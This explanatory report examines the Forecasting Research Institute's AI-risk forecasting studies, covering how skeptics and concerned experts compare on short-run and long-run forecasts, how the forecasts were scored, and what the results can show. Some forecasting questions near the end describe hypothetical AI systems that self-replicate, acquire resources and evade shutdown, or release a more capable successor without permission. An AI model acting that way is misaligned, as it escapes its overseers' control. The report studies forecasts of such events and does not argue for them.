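# Short-run forecasts of AI-risk skeptics and concerned experts: where they overlap and how little they were expected to settle

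## The long-run dispute and the forecasters who were asked about it

Researchers and forecasters disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction this century. In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists in the field signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other prominent AI researchers consider the danger remote. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran three studies in which people with opposed views expressed those views as probabilities, both for 2100 and for events that might happen by about 2030.

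Forecasts of the long-run risk differed widely. In the 2022 study, the median AI expert thought extinction through AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median generalist forecaster did. For a 2023 study, FRI chose participants because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the concerned group began with a median forecast of 25% for an existential catastrophe and the skeptics with 0.10%, a ratio of 250 to 1. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

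One would expect a gap that large to show up early. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of disaster by 2100 presumably expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, and perhaps governments to react too late, while someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand presumably expects the coming years to go differently. The two should then disagree about 2025 and 2030 as well, and one of them should turn out to be wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues treated such short-run disagreement as one of four possible explanations of the dispute, along with poor understanding of the other side's arguments, different expectations for the more distant future, and differences of worldview that have little to do with AI. In their example, two people disagree about how soon AI will write code that improves itself, but both think such a system would put humanity in serious danger. If both assume that the system exists,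 their estimates of the danger should converge.

Events have done little correcting so far. When the first 38 of the 2022 study's 172 questions had resolved, FRI compared people's accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, as it reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

A simpler explanation is that one side has not read the relevant research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, partly supports this. Many respondents knew little about the core ideas of AI safety research, and those who knew least were also the least worried. The causation could run the other way, though, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The explanation also fits badly with the 2023 skeptics, who read the material,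 talked for weeks with people who held the opposite view, and hardly changed their own views.

### FRI and its three studies

FRI gives its purpose, in *About FRI*, as advancing the science of forecasting to improve decisions on high-stakes issues. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, whose earlier work on prediction supplies most of the methods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that also funds work on AI risk, paid for the two smaller studies. The three overlap in time:

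- June to October 2022: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate, and tried to persuade one another. FRI released a long report in the summer of 2023, and a peer-reviewed article followed in 2025.
- May 2022 to October 2023: the conditional trees project, a search for better forecasting questions through interviews with 24 people. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, published the results in August 2024.
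- April to May 2023: an adversarial collaboration between 22 people, published in March 2024. In this format opponents have to describe each other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would move them.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

FRI drew on both experts and skilled forecasters. According to Atanasov (2023), one can find experts by reading résumés, but skilled forecasters have to show their accuracy on forecasts that are scored.

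A superforecaster is a generalist with such a score. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. The project won a forecasting tournament against four academic and industry teams. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that it covered 500 questions and more than a million forecasts over four years. By the project's own figures, its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the rival teams. They were also about a third more accurate than a prediction market in which US intelligence analysts traded with access to classified information. A company, Good Judgment Inc., now awards the title. FRI uses it a little more loosely. Of the eight superforecasters who rated questions for the conditional trees project, seven held the official designation and one had a comparable record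 without it.

That record is impressive but short-range. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and others found that on some types of question experts still beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two. Nobody has scored a forecaster on a horizon of nearly eighty years. The record is therefore a good reason to listen to a superforecaster's 2022 forecast about 2024, a weaker reason to listen to one about 2030, and hardly any direct support for one about 2100. AI was also unfamiliar to many of the superforecasters. Asked about the future price of computing power, one skeptic in the 2023 study wrote, "I'm operating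 completely outside of my area of expertise here."

To recruit domain experts for the 2022 tournament, FRI wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people replied. Two analysts sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 80 experts whom FRI selected, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Because three in five specialised in something other than AI, a figure for "the experts" as a whole can differ a good deal from a figure for the AI experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper from outside FRI, uses the tournament's forecasts as its gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe but notes that they are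 not necessarily correct.

The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields, as FRI itself cautioned. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members often treat AI risk as a leading priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about existential risk.

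### Why skeptics and superforecasters are not the same group

Superforecasters are defined by their forecasting track record rather than their opinion of AI risk, and they overlap only partly with the skeptics. Accounts of these studies often use the two terms interchangeably.

In 2023 FRI recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants based on their opinions about AI risk. The skeptics came from tournament participants who had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI expected the concerned participants to put an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Most were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew about AI, and Open Philanthropy staff had recommended some of them. All 11 counted as domain experts, but several also had strong public records on short-run questions. Skilled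 forecasters are not all skeptics. A commenter under FRI's 2023 announcement cited Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent recent record, whose estimates of AI catastrophe are higher than the average superforecaster's.

Many people fit neither camp. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk of extinction at 3%, would have fallen between the two groups. Even in the 2023 study, the highest opening forecast among the skeptics was 3%, just below the concerned group's lowest of 4%. The labels refer only to the probability a person gave, and several skeptics called themselves concerned about AI. One told the group that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

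The partial overlap limits what anyone can infer from a gap between the groups. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, where the participants were either experts with high concern or superforecasters with relatively little. Their forecasts could differ because of their views on risk, forecasting aptitude, professional training or something else, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The fact that superforecasters give lower numbers does not by itself show that forecasting skill leads to lower numbers.

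### What would count as the disaster

The studies did not all ask about the same event. The tournament asked about extinction, defined as the world population falling below 5,000, and the conditional trees project kept that definition. AI had to be the direct or proximate cause, which covered deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement within the preceding year. The tournament also had a milder category, catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

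The 2023 adversarial collaboration asked about an existential catastrophe by 2100, which happens if humanity goes extinct or suffers an "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse could take either of two forms:

- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100; or
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, again starting before 2100.

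For comparison, the world economy produced roughly $100 trillion in 2022. The definition is broader than extinction, so a percentage from 2023 and a percentage from the tournament do not measure quite the same risk. It is still very demanding. A war fought with AI weapons that killed half of humanity would not meet it if the survivors rebuilt, and neither would a future in which machines made every important decision while billions of people lived in reasonable comfort. Someone can expect either of these outcomes and still consistently give a low probability.

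### Resolution, conditional forecasts and cruxes

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so FRI looked for nearer-term questions that bear on it. A small example, adapted from one McCaslin and colleagues use to explain their method, makes the vocabulary easier to follow.

Ben's ultimate question, U, is whether his friend Anna will catch flu this winter, and he puts the chance at 20%. A nearer-term question, C, is whether she will get vaccinated by 1 November, which he puts at 50%. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known under rules fixed beforehand. A dated clinic record would resolve C, and a positive laboratory test before the end of March would resolve U, but a week in bed with a cough would not. Much of the work in writing forecasting questions goes into these rules. For example, "major progress" in understanding how AI systems work by 2030 becomes a question only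 when someone specifies what would count as major.

A conditional forecast is the probability that Ben gives to U on the assumption that C turns out a certain way. Say that he gives flu 10% if Anna gets the vaccine and 30% if she does not. These numbers have to fit his overall forecast, because

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C),

which here is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. FRI put the same kind of question to its participants in 2023: supposing that this short-run question resolves positively by 2030, what is your probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100? The answer need not express a belief about cause and effect. A thermometer reading can change a forecast of illness without making anybody ill.

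For Ben, the vaccination is a crux, a nearer question whose answer would change his forecast on the ultimate question. It is not a crux for his friend Carla, who believes this year's vaccine does not work and forecasts 20% whether or not Anna gets it. FRI ranked cruxes by how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast on average, taking into account how likely each answer is. An event that would greatly change someone's view but almost certainly will not happen therefore ranks low, although people discussing AI risk often call such an event a crux too.

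### Two claims that are easy to merge

People cite FRI's work as evidence that people who disagree about 2100 make similar forecasts for the next few years. This claim comes from the 2022 tournament, where the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that strong proponents of AI risk made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones.

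The other statement is that short-run answers, whatever they are, will do little to change anyone's mind about 2100. The main evidence comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Its participants disagreed on many short-run questions and gave similar forecasts on others, and they expected that resolving even one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the camps.

The example of Ben and Carla shows why neither statement implies the other. Both make the same short-run forecast, a 50% chance of vaccination, but Ben will change his flu forecast by ten percentage points when the clinic record arrives, while Carla won't change hers. If Carla instead thought vaccination was 90% likely, she and Ben would disagree sharply about the short-run question, and she would still have no reason to change her flu forecast when the record arrived. We therefore can't infer how much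 C matters to two people from how closely they agree about it, or the reverse.

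## Comparing forecasts: the 2022 tournament and the expert panel that followed

Of the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. FRI and Rose Hadshar reverse these two numbers in a post, but they also report that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the superforecasters must have been the larger group.

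### How the tournament worked

In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Philip Tetlock's research team described three time horizons: under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The final tournament had 59 questions, many of which participants answered for several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to answer more.

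Participants went through four stages, starting with forecasts they made alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, which FRI combined into mixed teams for the third stage. In the last stage, each team could read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way, and every team wrote a summary of the main reasons its members had given for higher or lower forecasts.

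FRI offered cash prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written explanations. The explanations had to make other participants' forecasts more accurate, so a persuasive argument for an inaccurate forecast should have earned nothing.

Forecasters can easily be rewarded for accuracy on a question that resolves in 2024, but not on extinction by 2100, because no one would be alive to collect a prize if it happened, and the prize would come 78 years later if it did not. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had noted a few months before the tournament that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good early proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts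 would forecast. Suppose a participant put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5%, and guessed 1% for the typical superforecaster and 4% for the typical AI expert. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. The participant's score would depend on how close the two guesses were to those medians, and not on the 5% forecast.

The method assumes that people who understand how others think are also better judges of the question itself. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores tend to make accurate short-range forecasts, but whether this holds for long-range forecasts is unknown. This matters because high scorers in both groups gave lower risks. The median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts (only five people).

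Superforecasters as a group scored better than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. Karger and colleagues add that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, though this doesn't mean the proponents are wrong about AI.

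### The forecasts for 2100

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, the milder outcome, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Of all the risks, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, in percentage points.

Four months of discussion did not close the gap. FRI reported in its announcement that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others. When FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their answers, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the tournament, *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. Forecasts did move somewhat on nearer and more concrete questions. The experts' forecasts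 of spending on computing power for the largest AI experiment in 2030 started far above the superforecasters' and fell considerably after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose slightly.

The two groups also agreed more about how to allocate resources than their probabilities would suggest. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a $50 billion budget in a world that had not yet spent anything on the problem. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every version of these questions, except that superforecasters gave nuclear risk more of the $50 billion in the closing survey. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded at the margin. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI below 1% can still think that an additional researcher should work on it.

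### The short-run comparison

FRI compared participants by profession and by how much AI worried them. In the second comparison, FRI found what it called surprising agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI risk. Extinction due to AI was still the largest area of long-run disagreement in the tournament.

Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so sorting people by their concern about AI partly sorts them by general pessimism. The most concerned group therefore saw the century as dangerous for several reasons, which makes its ordinary-looking short-run forecasts more striking.

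Superforecasters and experts disagreed on most questions, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, one of the posts that followed the tournament. The table gives medians for AI questions from the tournament. The last column divides the larger median by the smaller, using years from 2022 for dates.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 | 1.6 |
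| AI passes a Turing test, as the tournament defined it | 2045 | 2060 | 1.7 |
| Cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 | $65 million | $35 million | 1.9 |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI-caused extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| AI-caused extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
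| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's strongest secondary-school students. FRI has since checked both groups' forecasts for it, along with others. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

Experts and superforecasters agreed most clearly about AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Their forecasts of AI performance in 2030 differed little or not at all on three of them: MATH (competition mathematics), Massive Multitask Language Understanding (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). FRI concluded that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting progress to stall.

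The superforecasters put both milestones in the table about 1.6 times as far away as the experts did. The five-year gap on one looks small for a guess about something no machine has done, while the fifteen-year gap on the other looks like a real difference of opinion. Two questions are little evidence, but if the groups differ by a constant proportion about the speed of progress, the same underlying disagreement will produce forecasts that are close together for near dates and far apart for distant ones.

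In the risk rows, by contrast, the ratio between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts is largest for 2030 and shrinks towards 2100. The 2030 gap is tiny in percentage points, about a third of a point for catastrophe, but the AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups therefore disagreed about the risk in the short run as well as the long run, though both thought the short-run probability was small.

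### What "similar" could mean

"Agreement" in a study like this can mean at least two things, and one can be true without the other. The groups' medians may be so close that the difference doesn't matter in practice, or a statistical test may find no significant difference between the groups. When the groups are small, a nonsignificant result is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

The size of the groups that answered the AI risk questions, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts, gives an idea of the problem. With those numbers, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

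s × √(1/88 + 1/30) ≈ 0.21 s,

where s is the spread (the standard deviation) of individual forecasts. A difference has to reach about 0.41 s before the usual 5% test registers it. If individual answers to the Olympiad question had a spread of ten years, the test would need a gap of about four years, and it would miss a true gap of five years about one time in three. A comparison of the most and least concerned forecasters leaves out the people in the middle, so it also has fewer than 169 people to work with. There is an opposite danger as well. With 45 questions and a 5% threshold, about two would show a significant difference by luck even if the camps thought exactly alike.

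A version of this came up when readers of FRI's announcement discussed its margins of error. For the risk of extinction from all causes, the upper end of the 95% interval was two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. One reader pointed out that these intervals describe where the median member of a group stands, not how unsure each member is. A group can have a narrow interval around its median even if every member is very unsure of their own forecast.

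Karger and colleagues use a third standard in the journal version, saying that strong proponents of AI risk were not *extreme* in their short-run forecasts. People can meet that standard and still lean consistently to one side, for instance by expecting every milestone two years earlier than average. But the standard does rule out a near-term gap as large as the gap over 2100, and "not extreme" is probably the safest way to state what the tournament found.

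Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation for why the short-run forecasts are so much closer. A bad forecast about 2024 will embarrass the forecaster within two years, so people stay near the evidence. As that threat recedes, they look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and their forecasts move towards those beliefs. The abstract applies this to strong proponents of AI risk, but a skeptic who gives a long-run probability of one in a million is equally safe from embarrassment.

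Astral Codex Ten has a simpler explanation. Alexander argues that where clear past data existed, both groups used it properly and reached similar answers. They agreed on how much the planet would warm and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. FRI later reported that both expected about two declared emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. The groups disagreed about events without precedent, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. On this view, short-run questions produce agreement because they more often have past trends to extend, not because the dates are close.

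The groups' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 differed 35-fold. Such a catastrophe is near in time but has no precedent, so the gap seems to support Alexander. It does not settle the matter, because feedback is weak on this question too. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, that will not discredit anyone who put the chance at 0.35%.

Some of the superforecasters' own answers are also hard to reconcile. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates when transformative AI will become affordable, using inputs such as the price of computing power and the growth of spending on it. Transformative AI here means AI that brings world output in some year to more than 15% above its previous record. The model gives a probability of about 35% by 2070 when the superforecasters' tournament forecasts are used as inputs. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the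 median superforecaster, asked directly, said 3.75%. Superforecasters may reject the model's other assumptions, but a concerned reader who accepts them could use the superforecasters' own inputs and get a probability about nine times theirs.

### Criticism from participants and readers

Several participants thought the discussion had been poor. In a comment under FRI's announcement, one recalled spending around 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics and then waiting, often for more than a week, for a teammate's reaction, by which time they had forgotten the details. The team had a dozen members, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A member of one team said that only about a third of its members joined the discussion.

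FRI's finding that the most active participants did not change their minds either partly answers the complaint about bad discussion. Its fuller answer was the adversarial collaboration of 2023, which had fewer people and a single topic. Bad discussion can explain why people still disagreed about 2100 in October 2022, but it cannot easily explain why they agreed about the nearer questions, unless many of them had copied a figure from the background material.

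That is a possibility. The briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and some participants said they had borrowed from published forecasts. The way such questions are presented can also matter a great deal. In FRI's own survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown a few unlikely events as examples. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity under the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts already held considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. FRI had by then started a project on how to elicit very low probabilities. If the effect were even a hundredth as strong among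 participants, it would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction.

Another objection is that the experts may have lacked relevant expertise. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". It seemed to him that the experts had qualified by publishing respectable work on some catastrophic risk. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, and some of the experts did specialise in AI. But people who publish on AI work on many different things, and Alexander wondered whether some of these experts might "make robot arms".

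This weakness matters more for the forecasts of AI progress than for those of extinction, because nobody is an expert on extinction. Where both groups rely on general knowledge and published trend lines, they may give similar forecasts simply because they have the same information.

McCluskey also complained that, with 59 questions, the persuasion "seemed to be spread too thinly". He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disputes about when AI would become dangerous if its goals did not match ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the usual hype. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed, although he made some progress with one person who had thought that machines could never understand causality. Alexander noticed that the tournament had no question about superintelligence,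 meaning AI far beyond human ability, and had to use another forecasting site to guess what participants thought about it.

This objection applies directly to the 45 indicators, which FRI chose in advance. Agreement on them is informative only if they include questions on which the camps should differ. In McCluskey's reading of the benchmark result, everyone can expect the same test scores in 2030 and still disagree about whether a high score is a narrow trick or a sign of general intelligence. He thought this disagreement was a good part of the dispute.

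Alexander also pointed out that the forecasters had finished a month before ChatGPT appeared. A leak soon put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million, well above the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million. He nonetheless thought the tournament had exposed a real disagreement that neither bad incentives nor stupidity could explain, and he lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction through AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that neither group did better overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

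### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 FRI began a larger and more regular exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panelists answer a new set of questions about AI every month, and FRI plans to continue into 2028. The panel has 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the American public and more than 300 experts. The experts are 76 computer scientists (more than half of them professors), 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

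In LEAP, FRI collects each person's forecasts and written reasons and can follow how they change over three years. Unlike the tournament, LEAP has no teams or persuasion stage.

In the early results, published as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts expected large effects but disagreed a great deal about them. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist in 18% of American working hours (roughly four times the level at the time), use 7% of the country's electricity (roughly seven times) and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults (roughly two and a half times). Across all questions, disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts.

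Profession explains little of the disagreement among the experts. FRI compared the four kinds of expert in pairs, question by question, and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not systematically skeptical, nor were industry staff systematically excited. The differences between individuals are much larger. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

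Superforecasters and experts were also close. In the early waves, the superforecasters expected slightly less progress where the two groups differed, but this difference had faded by spring 2026. FRI asked how long a task the best AI systems would complete with 80% reliability at the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. The experts' median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

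The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), FRI reports forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. If such an event occurs, superforecasters and experts both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by about the end of 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Together, these forecasts imply about a one in six chance of such an event in the next five years. Most panelists had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

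Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as blocking a first release because Anthropic had already released both models.

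In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts, but in 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did and thought a serious accident more likely. Superforecasters may have changed their minds after watching four years of rapid progress. The shift may also reflect who the experts were. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, while FRI recruited LEAP's from universities, companies and policy institutes. The two panels are too different to compare directly.

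FRI's reports on LEAP group panelists by profession and by whether they are superforecasters, not by how likely they think a catastrophe is, so they do not directly compare skeptics with concerned experts. The close medians for experts and superforecasters in 2026 are compatible with a deep split within each group between the worried and the unworried, but also with no connection between worry and near-term forecasts. FRI could find out from its own data, because the same panelists have answered questions about both catastrophe and progress. It could compare forecasts for the end of 2026 from the quarter of panelists who gave the highest risks with those from the quarter who gave the lowest.

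### The dispute over the scenario question

One of LEAP's questions drew criticism as soon as the first report appeared. It describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but people still make nearly all real scientific discoveries. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. A moderate scenario lies between them. FRI initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

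Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It also includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and panelists who expected less had no separate option. One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* their expectations, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. But the author accepted that FRI should have said "best matching" when reporting the results.

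A more serious objection was that the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. Similarly, a poll analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote is not giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

How much this matters depends on how united the panel will be in 2030. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case every panelist will vote "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The expected vote for "rapid" is 0.23 × 100%, or 23%, the same as the probability. Another expert is certain that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. This expert also answers 23%, despite giving rapid progress no chance, so readers can't distinguish the two views from the answers. A third expert,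 who gives a 51% chance to unmistakably rapid progress, might reasonably answer 51%, the average of the possible votes, or 100%, the most likely vote.

The FRI author defended the format as a known technique. It lets researchers reward forecasts on questions with no objective answer by using the panel's later judgment as the answer. FRI nevertheless changed the report's wording in late 2025 to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

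The distinction matters more now that FRI has used slow and rapid progress as conditions for other forecasts. In the ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Calculating an overall probability to compare with the 12% from the tournament's AI experts would also require the conditional figure for the moderate scenario and the probability of each scenario, which the predicted vote shares do not provide.

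## What agreement on a short-run question can and cannot show

If skeptics and concerned participants give the same forecast for an event in 2030, an onlooker will learn nothing from the outcome about which camp to believe. The participants, like Ben in the flu example, may still learn something from it about 2100. FRI's measures, value of information (VOI) and value of discrimination (VOD), concern the participants' own forecasts.

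### An observer choosing between the camps

Take an observer who has no opinion about AI and wants to know which camp to trust. The observer treats each camp's forecast as the probability of the event if that camp is right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × Bayes factor.

The odds here are the probability that the concerned camp is right divided by the probability that the skeptics are. The Bayes factor is the probability the concerned camp gave to what happened divided by the probability the skeptics gave to it. Every yes-or-no question therefore has two possible Bayes factors, one for each answer.

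In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both camps gave a median probability of 20% that, by 2030, supporters of one major American party would be at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority. The Bayes factor is 20/20 = 1 for a yes and 80/80 = 1 for a no, so neither outcome should change an observer's relative confidence in the two camps. Even if both camps had said 1% and the event had happened, both forecasts would look poor, but the observer would still have no reason to prefer one camp to the other.

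The camps were much further apart on what this report calls the METR question. METR, known as ARC Evals at the time, tests whether leading AI systems have dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that such systems can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The concerned median was 25% and the skeptics' median 1%. For an observer who begins at even odds:

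- a yes has a Bayes factor of 25/1 = 25, which takes the concerned camp from 50% to about 96%;
- a no has a Bayes factor of 75/99 ≈ 0.76, which takes it from 50% to about 43%.

Even the concerned camp thought "no" was the more likely answer, so the observer should expect a small move towards the skeptics, with some chance of a very large move towards the concerned camp. The size of the move also depends on the observer's starting view. An observer who initially gave the concerned camp only a 10% chance of being right would raise that to 74% after a yes and lower it to 8% after a no.

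With several questions, the observer can multiply the Bayes factors, provided the answers are independent of one another whichever camp is right. Five such questions like the METR question, all answered no, would lower the observer's probability that the concerned camp is right from 50% to 20%. But questions about AI are rarely independent. If progress stalls, that alone might make all five answers no, and together they would be little more evidence than one. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants for forecasts that assumed several answers at once, so nobody can calculate the combined factor from their data.

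Evidence also accumulates slowly across questions on which the camps nearly agree. Suppose the camps gave 55% and 50% on each of 45 independent yes-or-no questions, the number of indicators in the tournament's comparison, and the true probability was 55% each time. The combined Bayes factor would typically be about 1.25, which would raise an observer's confidence in the camp that said 55% from 50% to 56%.

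This arithmetic needs care because a Bayes factor compares only the two camps, and both may be wrong. Another 2023 question was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software that was better than itself at writing AI and release it without permission. The median forecast was 10% among the concerned and 2% among the skeptics. If this happened, our observer would assign an 83% probability to the concerned camp being right, even though both camps had considered the event unlikely. A forecast of 60% would have been more accurate than either camp's, but an observer who considers only the two camps cannot reach that conclusion.

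A camp's median forecast also doesn't follow from its belief about AI risk. The skeptics think AI will probably not destroy us by 2100, but their forecasts on the METR question ranged from 0.0001% to 25%, with a median of 1%. If the observer thinks of a camp as a collection of people, any one of whom could be right, the average is a better figure than the median. The averages were 28.9% for the concerned experts and 5.4% for the skeptics. With these, the Bayes factor for a yes falls from 25 to about 5, and the observer's probability that the concerned camp is right rises to 84% instead of 96%. The result for a no hardly changes.

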